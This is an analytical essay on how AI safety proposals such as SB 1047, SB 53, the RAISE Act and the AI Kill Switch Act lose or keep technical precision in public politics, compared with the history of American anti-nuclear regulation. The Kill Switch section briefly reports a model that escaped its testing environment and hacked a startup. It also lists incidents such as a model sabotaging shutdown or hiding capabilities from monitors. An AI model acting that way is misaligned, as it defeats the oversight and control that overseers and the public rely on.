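Up to December 2026, the wide conflict clearly helped safety advocates block federal preemption of state AI laws. A broad coalition stopped preemption in the budget bill, it failed again in the defense bill, and states continued to legislate. Advocates gained less from passing new laws, and those gains came mostly from the states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. California's law, for example, involved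 much more negotiation with the industry than the vetoed SB 1047. Quieter bargaining produced these laws after the wide conflict had kept Congress from preempting them.

Passing federal safety standards may require a trade over preemption of state AI laws. Trump has wanted preemption since 2025 and needs Congress to get it in full, while safety advocates want federal standards and probably need his signature. None of the three December bills contains that trade. If negotiations begin in 2027, safety advocates may have to decide how strong a federal law must be before they give up the state powers they helped to save.

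## How safety proposals can lose technical precision in mass politics

Most of the rules that AI safety advocates want are technically precise, meaning that their effect depends on exact definitions, thresholds, tests or procedures that few voters will ever read. As public conflict over AI widens, it brings in many people who support or oppose these rules without knowing the details, and the details can change or disappear.

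### What the terms of a rule do

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener wrote and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows how much a safety proposal depends on its details. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces a late version of the text.

1. Whom it covers: anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, if that much computing would cost over $100 million at average cloud prices.
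2. What they must test: whether the model could reasonably cause or materially enable a "critical harm," such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does $500 million of damage.
3. When the duty starts: before the developer uses the model for anything beyond training and evaluating it. A written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down must exist even earlier, before training begins.
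4. Who checks: an independent auditor, whom the developer hires every year from 2026, and who reports on whether the developer is complying.

Changing one word can change whom the bill covers. The bill joins its compute and cost conditions with "and," so a model must meet both. The chip in the earlier calculation did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the training run costs $139 million and the bill applies. If the price falls to $1, the same run costs $69 million and the bill no longer applies, although the model is just as dangerous. If the conditions were joined with "or," the bill would still cover the model.

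A regulator could not have fixed this because, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a state agency could update the computing threshold starting in 2027 but could not change the dollar amounts.

The timing of the assessment matters just as much. If SB 1047 had required one only before public release, a company could have used an untested model internally for a year, including to build its successor. Safety advocates worry about this, and the bill's wording would have prevented it.

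Other bills cover developers based on their revenue. The table applies three common measures to three invented developers, assuming chips cost $2 an hour.

| Developer | Over 10^26 operations | Computing worth over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established company: 3 × 10^26 operations, $417 million of computing, $5 billion revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New laboratory: the same model, no revenue yet | Yes | Yes | No |
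| Efficient company: 8 × 10^25 operations, $111 million of computing, $1 billion revenue | No | Yes | Yes |

SB 1047 would have covered the established company and the new laboratory. A bill that combined the cost and revenue tests would also cover the established company, but it would cover the efficient company instead of the new laboratory. A campaigner could describe either bill as "safety rules for the biggest AI companies."

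### What happened to SB 1047 in public

Supporters simplified the bill too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* and a supporters' page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, explained which models it covered mainly by the $100 million figure. That was a fair description for startups, since a developer who spent far less was exempt however many operations it used in training. But it made SB 1047 sound like a law about expensive models rather than dangerous ones, and the governor later made a similar objection.

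The opponents' best-known claim, that the bill would send AI developers to jail, had some basis in the early text. The April version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) stated that it would expand the crime of perjury, because developers had to certify certain things to a new state office. One was a "positive safety determination," which excused a developer from most of the bill's duties. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, this determination meant that the developer could reasonably rule out that a model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability.

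Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. A developer who honestly misjudged a model would not have committed it, while one who lied to the state about a model might have. In the summer of 2024, some investors and startup founders left out this distinction and warned that founders could go to prison. Wiener publicly denied this, but his denial took longer to state than the accusation because it required explaining perjury law.

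The legislature then amended the bill on August 19 and August 22, according to LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The amendments replaced the criminal penalties with civil ones, scrapped the proposed state office, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. They also changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe to "reasonable care."

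Some of this was ordinary redrafting, and Anthropic had asked for several of the changes. But the bill lost its strongest penalty for lying about a model, at least partly because of an inaccurate description. The concession did not win over the main opponents. OpenAI published its letter against the bill on August 21, between the two sets of amendments.

Safety advocates did not cause all of this by going public. The state Senate had passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May, with little national attention. The companies and investors who disliked the bill were losing in Sacramento, and they did much to widen the conflict. Startup founders, open-source programmers and academics joined the dispute, and Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress came out against the bill. Safety advocates also recruited supporters, including Hollywood actors, but their silence would not have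 kept the conflict small.

The legislature passed the amended bill anyway, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and computation rather than by the risks they posed. He warned that it could give the public a "false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

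Newsom was right that the bill had a gap. It could have missed a small model trained on biological data, whereas Biden's 2023 order had set a lower threshold for such models. But Newsom partly confused the threshold with the assessment. The threshold only determined which developers had to assess their models, and it was in the assessment that they had to consider the actual risk.

Newsom thought the bill covered too few models, while the startups feared that it covered too many developers. If Wiener had lowered the threshold to satisfy Newsom, the warnings to startups would have become more accurate. In a wide conflict, a bill's sponsors may face conflicting objections that no single text can answer.

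### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

SB 1047 would also have required companies to be able to shut down the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Two years later, a bill in Congress took its name from that idea.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. Rozen (2026) reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the bill came days after OpenAI announced that one of its models had gone rogue during a security test. The model, a pre-release version of GPT-5.6 Sol, had escaped its testing environment and hacked a tech startup, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

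The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. Companies would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown, and a company's appeal would not suspend the order. Ignoring the order could cost a company $20 million a day.

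But the secretary could give that order only after finding that a "covered incident" had already occurred. Some covered incidents could happen before anyone is hurt, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown or hiding a capability from a monitoring system. Others are disasters, such as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The bill does not require companies to test a model before releasing it.

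The definition also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, or during other structured testing. The exclusion is reasonable because companies would test less if every bad result could lead to a shutdown order, but the incident that prompted the bill began in a security test.

The government could argue that the test ended when the model left its controlled environment, while the company could argue that the whole episode was part of the test. Officials could not settle the question by regulation. The bill requires them to update every year which companies and systems it covers, but does not let them redefine a covered incident.

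The new laboratory in the table would also be exempt, because the bill covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. A laboratory could therefore build a very capable first model without having to provide a switch.

One endorsement on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website accurately described the bill as creating a duty to keep the ability to shut systems down and an emergency power to use that ability after a serious incident. Someone who hears only the bill's title could reasonably imagine that it does more, such as appointing an official to watch for dangerous models and stop them in time.

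The title still has political value. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who endorsed a "kill switch" in October, would be unlikely to endorse a graduated deployment-corrections framework, one of the bill's own terms. But endorsing a kill switch does not commit him to this text, because a law that only required companies to write a shutdown plan could have the same name.

### Demands from allies

Allies can change a proposal by adding to it. In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a nationwide stop to AI data center construction. Under the Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, construction could resume only after Congress passed laws on a long list of subjects.

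One of the laws needed to end the moratorium would require federal review and approval of AI products before release, which safety advocates want. The others would have to prevent AI from displacing workers, share the companies' wealth with the public, keep new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, give nearby communities a veto, end subsidies and guarantee union jobs. If Congress passed an excellent law on testing models but had not yet dealt with electricity bills, the moratorium would continue.

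The bill sets numerical thresholds for buildings but no comparable ones for models. It covers sites that run AI models at scale, and also sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or equipment to deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. It calls for approval of "artificial intelligence products," a phrase that could include a photo filter, and leaves later laws to specify the tests and the agency.

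Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, called the list a "progressive policy grab bag" in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. She thought combining so many problems made Congress less likely to solve any of them. She also objected to the bill's ban on exporting advanced AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. A country with strict model testing could lose access to American chips because it lacked labor rules like the bill's.

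One reader replied that combining these things made the bill useful, because people worried about jobs or the environment would also hear about the dangers of AI from someone who took their concerns seriously. This is a sensible account of how coalitions form, but it assumes that people who join over electricity prices will still want outside testing once prices fall, which nobody has yet shown.

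Sanders has since separated some of the demands by presenting a bill about AI systems themselves. The bill, which he and other lawmakers presented in September, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

### Data centers as a substitute target

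A data center is easier to campaign against than an AI model because people can see it, hear its cooling system and vote on its permit. The largest set of local votes on data centers so far was in November 2026, when 40 of 41 measures went against them.

Of the 38 such measures known in September, 31 had qualified through citizen petitions, according to Montminy (2026) in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, a tally for a lobbying firm. Many set a limit of 25 megawatts. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, the towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers above that size, while Granville, Piqua and others banned them outright, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects.

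The total slightly overstates the legal effect, because some of the measures were only advisory. It is a much worse measure of support for AI safety, because the worries Trapnell lists, such as water use and noise, are about the buildings.

The 25-megawatt limit shows how loosely a building's size corresponds to the danger of a model. Suppose each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. A data center just under the limit could then run about 18,000 chips. At the same speed as before, they would reach 10^26 operations in:

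10^26 / (18,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.4 × 10^7 seconds, or about 160 days

A developer could therefore use a building that complies with the ban to train, in less than six months, a model large enough to meet SB 1047's computing threshold. Newer chips would shorten that time.

Together, local limits might still slow the growth of computing power. Hashim reported that Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term moratoria that could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of US data center capacity. Suppose that capacity would otherwise double in a year, from 100 units to 200, and that the moratoria stop 45% of the increase. Capacity would then end the year at 155 units, a level it would otherwise have reached after about seven and a half months, so the industry would be roughly four and a half months behind. If companies built half of the missing capacity elsewhere, the delay would shrink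 to about two months.

Companies have strong reasons to build elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, and that a company should be willing to pay at least double US electricity prices to open a year sooner. Purser cites Singapore, which paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022 while companies kept building elsewhere in the region, including in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

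Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a frontier developer could not escape American restrictions by moving, partly because much of its computing power is in the United States and other American companies could not legally help it leave. This is a good answer to the claim that federal safety rules would drive developers abroad. The argument applies less to a town's building ban, which a company can obey by building in the next county or another country.

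The location of data centers can also affect risk. In March 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East (Brookings, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, 2026). A model stored in a less secure country may be easier to steal or harder for American inspectors to reach.

Even where companies don't move, a shortage of computing power need not slow frontier training, because a company can give its next model priority and ration what is left among its customers. The limits might then slow chatbots before they delay superintelligence.

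A delay of a few months could still help if Congress used it to pass a testing law or researchers used it to make models safer. But the ballot measures require neither, and companies can keep training models in existing data centers without outside testing. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) made a similar objection from the left, calling a halt to construction a "tempting shortcut" that would not produce democratic oversight of AI.

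### What private bargaining removes

Proposals also lose content when the public is not involved. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a rewrite with the bill's sponsors while the industry lobbied for changes. The agreed version dropped the bar on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, though it added a state office to oversee developers.

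So safety advocates cannot protect a bill just by keeping the public out. A false description helped to remove a penalty from SB 1047, whereas the negotiators in New York understood the text well and deliberately removed its most demanding duty. The New York bill remained precise, with exact definitions and deadlines, but it required less. Public support might have helped there, since Hochul would have had to explain why she was removing a ban on releasing dangerous models.

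SB 53, the transparency law that Wiener wrote after the veto, is the best evidence that technical content can survive mass politics. It uses the same 10^26 threshold that Newsom had criticized and adds heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

One definition even became stricter during revision. An earlier version defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or do $1 billion of damage, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), lowers the number of people to 50.

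The final law kept the earlier version's definitions of whom it covers and what counts as a catastrophe, but dropped the requirement for independent audits from 2030. Developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but nobody outside the company has to verify that it follows its plan.

SB 53 also provides little evidence of how a precise bill would fare in a wide conflict, because it never faced one on the scale of the fight over SB 1047. The state Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), but at that point it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and public computing resources. Wiener added the transparency rules in July, after an expert group convened by Newsom recommended similar measures.

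### Whether simple rules are harder to evade

People who want a pause argue that precision is overrated, because every exact term gives a company's lawyers something to dispute. Under SB 1047, developers would have estimated the cost of their own training runs. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could dispute whether a test still counted as one. A rule that nobody may train a larger model leaves less to dispute, and the public can understand it well enough to notice a violation.

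Simple rules leave fewer loopholes, but they still need definitions. If a town bans data centers above 25 megawatts, a company may propose one that uses 24. Sanders' moratorium counts neighboring sites under common control as one data center, so that companies can't avoid it by splitting a project into smaller sites, and its definition fills most of a page as a result. A ban on superintelligence is even harder to apply, because a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. To stop the training in time, officials would need a proxy such as the amount of computation.

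A pause based on computation has one large advantage over a testing law. Officials would only have to measure how much computing a company used, which they can partly check from its chips and electricity. They would not have to judge whether a model is safe, which is the hardest part of any testing law and the part companies know most about. But the rule would stop some harmless large models and allow some dangerous small ones, as Newsom complained about SB 1047.

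The advantage also lasts only as long as the pause. Most proposals would end the pause once developers can show that their models are safe, and someone would then have to decide what evidence is enough.

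## Anti-nuclear mobilization and the restrictions it produced

Civilian nuclear power has a much longer record than frontier AI laws, which are too new to show how precise rules and blunt bans work out over decades. American critics of nuclear power won an exacting safety rule in 1973 and a state ban on new plants in 1976, in very different ways.

### A closed arrangement

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also made the country's nuclear weapons, both to promote the new industry and to keep it safe. Walker and Wellock (2010) judge in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that these duties proved incompatible within one agency. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the technology before it got started. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised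 the AEC for Congress, mostly complained that reactors were being developed too slowly.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call this kind of arrangement a policy monopoly. A few institutions make the decisions, and the subject's favorable public image gives everyone else little reason to interfere.

The doubts that did arise came mostly from inside the regulatory process. In 1956 the AEC's advisory committee of outside reactor experts had reservations about a proposed breeder reactor on Lake Erie, but the AEC granted the construction permit. Ten years later the same committee pressed the AEC to study what would happen if a reactor's core melted.

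### The dispute over emergency cooling

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more water before the fuel melts. Until the mid-1960s the AEC assumed that the containment building around the reactor would hold even if this system failed. In 1967 a task force concluded that it might not hold at the larger plants that utilities were ordering, so public safety depended much more on the emergency cooling.

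Researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling in late 1970 and early 1971 on an electrically heated model core, 9 inches long instead of the usual 144. They let the cooling water escape through a break, then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break. Nobody had predicted this result, which cast doubt on the calculations used to license reactors. It did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

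The AEC tried to keep the tests from the public and even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it issued interim rules, which the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded two years earlier to protest the misuse of technology, called "operationally vague and meaningless." Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the group's reservations. The AEC opened public hearings in January 1972.

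Ford and Kendall (1974) list the participants as the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a consortium of eighteen utilities, and an alliance of sixty citizens' groups, with the Union of Concerned Scientists as its technical arm. The alliance could question the other side's witnesses and did so for more than 50 of the first 122 hearing days, according to the AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973). The staff released tens of thousands of pages, including internal memoranda and early drafts, and put on the record the views of two of its members who largely disagreed with its original position.

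Much of the argument concerned the thin zirconium-alloy tubes that hold the fuel. Hot steam oxidizes the tubes and makes them brittle, and the shock of cold emergency cooling water can then shatter them. If the fragments block the flow of water, the core can still overheat.

At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a researcher named Hobson heated pieces of tube in steam, plunged them into water and crushed them. *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) reports that pieces heated to 2,400°F were far more brittle than pieces heated to 2,200°F, even when a similar thickness of sound metal remained. At the higher temperature, the sound metal absorbs enough oxygen to become brittle too. The staff therefore proposed lowering the maximum temperature from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and adding an oxidation limit of 17% of the tube wall.

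The 17% limit depends on using the Baker-Just equation, which estimates how fast steam oxidizes the metal. If that equation gives 17% for an accident and a more accurate one gives 13%, a company that switched to the second equation but kept the 17% limit could let its tubes become more brittle than the tests allowed. The citizens' groups had physicists who could spot the difference, which hardly any voter could have done.

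The AEC adopted both limits in December 1973. As a result, some manufacturers redesigned their fuel, and one utility closed an older plant rather than upgrade it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *No Undue Risk*. Many critics had wanted a shutdown, but in 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to close or slow down twenty plants, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975).

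A speaker at a Nuclear Regulatory Commission meeting remarked that engineers had relied on the two numbers for more than 30 years. Later experiments, however, showed that metal containing a lot of hydrogen can turn brittle well below 17% oxidation. Hache and Chung think the experts of 1973 had not fully recognized this effect.

### How the conflict widened

By then the AEC faced several other disputes. Nuclear plants discharged warm water that could harm fish, and a 1969 article in *Sports Illustrated* brought that complaint to people who had never thought about reactor cores. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, argued that permitted radiation levels could cause 32,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received the maximum dose. Most radiation experts thought this greatly exaggerated the danger. The AEC nevertheless proposed in June 1971 to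 cut permissible releases by a factor of about 100, but many of its critics were unimpressed.

A month later, a federal appeals court ruled in a case over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery of the Act." Utilities with nearly finished plants now expected long delays. Baumgartner and Jones argue that the monopoly collapsed as opponents found courts, committees and state governments that the AEC did not control, and as the technology's image changed from progress to danger.

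Congress then broke up the AEC. President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started work on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Critics had long compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, and the NRC, unlike the AEC, had no duty to promote nuclear power. But President Nixon had asked for a new agency partly to speed up licensing, so the critics won this reform with help from people who wanted more reactors.

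Protests also moved to construction sites. In 1975 local farmers and winegrowers, joined by students, occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany, and the utility never built the reactor. Their success inspired the Clamshell Alliance, which occupied the Seabrook site in New Hampshire in the spring of 1977, where police arrested 1,414 people.

Seabrook still got its operating license in 1990, seventeen years after its owners applied to build it. The reactor cost over $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts, or about $5,200 per kilowatt. The Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts, licensed in 1960 without protest, had cost $39 million for 175 megawatts, or about $220 per kilowatt. Allowing for inflation, Seabrook cost roughly five times as much per kilowatt.

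Delay explains part of that. Suppose a utility borrows $3 billion at 10% to build a plant, which then stands idle for three years while opponents contest its license. The extra interest is:

$3 billion × (1.1^3 − 1) = about $1 billion

Opponents who lose every hearing can therefore still make a plant much more expensive, and other utilities will notice.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979, began when a relief valve stuck open. The control panel did not make clear what was happening. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators cut its flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. At the 1972 hearings, the board had considered whether the cooling system could control an accident that had already begun, but had excluded questions about causes and likelihood, over the citizens' groups' objections. A rule written precisely for one danger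 can fail to cover others, such as operators misreading a gauge.

Very little radiation escaped, but afterward the NRC tightened operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at each plant, and set up an office to study malfunctions. Similar faults had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together.

The NRC also required evacuation plans for the area within ten miles of each plant, which gave governors a new way to block a plant. Mario Cuomo of New York refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and its owner eventually agreed not to operate it. Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts tried the same tactic against the Seabrook plant, just across the state line. In 1988 the NRC decided that it could approve a utility's own plan if a state would not cooperate, which allowed Seabrook to open.

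### California in 1976

California voted on Proposition 15, the first of several statewide ballot measures on nuclear power, on June 8, 1976. Supporters wanted to slow the technology down and force the industry to deal with unresolved safety questions, according to the campaign pamphlet *Nuclear Power* (Brown, FitzGerald and colleagues, 1976).

Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) sets out the initiative's terms. Federal law capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million. If that cap still applied after a year, every existing plant would have to drop to 60% of its licensed power. Within five years, two-thirds of the legislature would also have to confirm that the safety systems worked and that the waste could be stored safely. Otherwise the plants would lose another 10 percentage points a year until they closed in 1987.

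Supporters called these conditions safeguards, while opponents called them a disguised shutdown. The opponents had a strong case, because Congress had just renewed the liability cap by an overwhelming majority and no California company or official could remove it. In the 40-member state Senate, 14 members could have closed every plant in the state by withholding the required two-thirds vote.

The utilities and manufacturers opposing Proposition 15 had $7 million to spend, while its supporters had $1 million. The measure lost with 32.5% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)*. So far this looks like a wide conflict that the opponents won because they had more money.

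But six days before the vote, the legislature had enacted three milder bills. One barred new plants until a federal agency approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste. Another set a similar condition for reprocessing spent fuel, and the third ordered a study of building reactors underground. Existing plants and those well under construction were exempt. Environmental Law Reporter said the bills might have persuaded undecided voters that the initiative was premature. It also noted that the bills could halt new plants, which was one goal of some of the initiative's supporters.

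A survey of more than 1,000 adults helps explain why waste was a good subject for a compromise. Hensler and Hensler (1979), in *Evaluating nuclear power*, found that most people knew very little about nuclear plants, and that their knowledge was almost unrelated to whether they liked the plants. Their views were most closely tied to whether they believed radioactive waste was likely to harm future generations. The waste law addressed that fear without taking away any electricity Californians already used.

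Before the vote, the state had three nuclear plants operating, four under construction and 24 planned, according to *Special Report*, a newspaper's election coverage. Utilities finished the four under construction but built none of the 24 planned.

The ban also survived in court. In 1983 the US Supreme Court ruled that only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, but that a state may refuse new plants for economic reasons. It accepted California's argument that a plant with nowhere to send its waste was a poor investment. Lawyers who defend state AI laws against preemption may find the ruling useful, because California's stated purpose decided the case.

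The federal government has still not opened a permanent repository for high-level waste, so a condition that sounded temporary in 1976 was still keeping California's ban on new reactors in force in 2025. Nobody in the state could meet that condition, however safe a new reactor might be.

### Austria and Germany

On November 5, 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters opposed starting the completed Zwentendorf nuclear plant, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives who supported nuclear power a reason to vote no. Parliament banned nuclear power stations the next month, and Zwentendorf never ran. Unlike Californians, who had a milder law as an alternative when they voted, Austrians had to choose between a working reactor and none.

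Germany's phase-out took much longer. The protesters of the 1970s helped found the Green Party, which entered the federal parliament in 1983 and the government in 1998. A 2002 law limited the operating lives of existing reactors. Angela Merkel's government extended them in 2010, then reversed itself within months, after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. It closed eight of the 17 reactors almost at once and set closing dates for the rest. The last three shut in April 2023, 48 years after the occupation at Wyhl.

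### Whether the movement stopped nuclear power

In the United States, orders for new reactors collapsed too early for Three Mile Island to have caused it. American utilities ordered a record 41 reactors in 1973, but only 13 from 1975 through 1978, all of which they later canceled. The collapse also came before the mass arrests at Seabrook and the California law.

A better explanation is that electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities expected. They had been planning for growth of about 7% a year, which nearly doubles demand in ten years. At 3% a year, demand grows by only 34% over the same period, so a utility needs about a third of the new capacity it had planned. Utilities also canceled coal plants in these years, which an anti-nuclear movement can't explain.

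This also limits the effect that can be attributed to California's ban, since utilities in states without a ban completed none of the reactors they ordered in those four years either. The law may have mattered more later, when companies elsewhere started to consider new plants again.

Cost was the other problem, and the movement may have had more influence on it. Charles Komanoff calculated in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that the real cost per unit of nuclear capacity was 142% higher for plants finished in 1978 than for those finished in 1971. He thought regulators had to demand more of each reactor as the number of reactors grew, to keep the total risk from growing too.

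The physicist Bernard Cohen, who supported nuclear power, blamed regulation more harshly in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). He estimated that longer construction had doubled the cost of a plant and that extra labor and materials had doubled it again. He attributed the new rules to public fear rather than new knowledge. The cooling rule is evidence against that as a general claim, since it followed from a failed test and a series of laboratory measurements.

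Others blamed management. In 1985 *Forbes* called the nuclear program "the largest managerial disaster in business history." *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising labor. It also found that containment buildings more than doubled in cost by 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of that increase. The effects of regulation and management are still hard to separate, because a rule that changes halfway through construction also creates work for supervisors.

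The movement probably made a weak investment weaker. It might have achieved much less against an industry with soaring demand.

### Why countries differed

France and the United States faced the same oil crisis, but France built a large fleet of reactors while American utilities stopped ordering them, so economics doesn't explain everything. Herbert Kitschelt, in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), compared four democracies on how easily outsiders could influence policy and how well the state could carry out its decisions.

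| Country | Access for outsiders | State's ability to carry out policy | What opponents achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Low | High | Little change in the program |
| West Germany | Low | Low | Occupations, lawsuits and stalemate |
| United States | High | Low | New procedures, delays and higher costs |
| Sweden | High | High | A real change of policy through elections |

James Jasper disagreed with this emphasis on institutions. In *Nuclear Politics* (1990) he compared France, Sweden and the United States, which had similar nuclear plans and protest movements in the early 1970s. He argued that the outcome depended more on which officials won the arguments inside government. In France, enthusiasts for the technology held the key posts, while in the United States people who asked about costs gained influence.

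In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, a later study of 18 countries before Chernobyl, Felix Kolb concluded that public opinion, conflict among elites, political institutions and the viability of the movement's goals all mattered, but that which of them mattered depended on the goal. For example, a movement may need a sympathetic court to stop one plant but a split in the government to end a national program.

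### What the bans cost, and how long they lasted

The best-known estimate of the cost of a nuclear phase-out comes from *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, which studies the shutdown of about half of Germany's nuclear capacity after Fukushima. Using hourly records from power plants, they trained a statistical model to predict how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity.

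"The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out", a 2019 working paper, estimated that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that came from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The version published in 2022 gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, with deaths still the largest part.

The working paper's figures imply a value of about $7.6 million for each death, and a lower value would reduce the total substantially. A more basic objection is that the comparison holds wind and solar power constant. If the phase-out helped build political support for renewable energy, as many German environmentalists believe, that benefit would offset some of the harm from coal pollution. Europe's cap on carbon emissions also means that extra emissions in Germany may partly displace emissions elsewhere, though the cap doesn't protect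 people near coal plants from soot. I don't expect these objections to eliminate the cost, since Germany could have expanded renewables and closed coal plants first.

The estimate applies to closing working reactors. California's law exempted those, so its effect depends on how many new reactors companies would otherwise have built. They would probably have built few or none in the law's first decades.

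Critics can claim some safety gains in return. They helped bring about stricter cooling limits and an independent regulator, with a legally protected research office that works only on safety. It is hard to say how many accidents these changes prevented, because serious reactor accidents are rare with or without any single rule. But none of them required closing a working plant and burning coal instead, so they are much easier to defend than the German phase-out.

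Bans on nuclear power proved durable but not permanent. Wisconsin repealed its 1983 restrictions in 2016, and Kentucky repealed its 1984 law a year later. In 2021 Montana's legislature repealed restrictions that voters had approved in 1978. West Virginia repealed its 1996 ban in 2022, and Illinois lifted its 1987 ban for small reactors in 2023. Belgium dropped its phase-out law in 2025 after 22 years. Most of these laws lasted a generation, long enough for climate change to alter the case for nuclear power. Demand from data centers has since strengthened that case. The owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had closed it for economic reasons, but in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy its output if it reopens.

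### What carries over to AI

People in the AI dispute draw opposite lessons from this history. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen called the precautionary thinking that held back nuclear power "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime." In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, listed nuclear energy among the valuable technologies that worries about safety or ethics had slowed, as evidence that AI could be slowed too. Both overstate the effect of opposition in the United States, where slow demand and high costs caused much of the slowdown.

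The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a third argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), that accidents had kept nuclear power from fulfilling much of its promise, so anyone who wants the benefits of AI should want it to be safe. His account of nuclear power fits Germany after Fukushima better than the United States, where utilities had placed their last reactor orders of that era before Three Mile Island.

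The cooling hearings are the most encouraging precedent for advocates of technically precise rules. Public criticism helped push the AEC to hold them, and people who understood metallurgy then used them to get better numbers. Precise rules are therefore possible during a wide public conflict if outsiders have a forum where they can see documents and question witnesses. Safety advocates had no such forum for frontier AI in late 2026, when the government was using classified tests to decide which models its framework covered, but a new regulator could create one.

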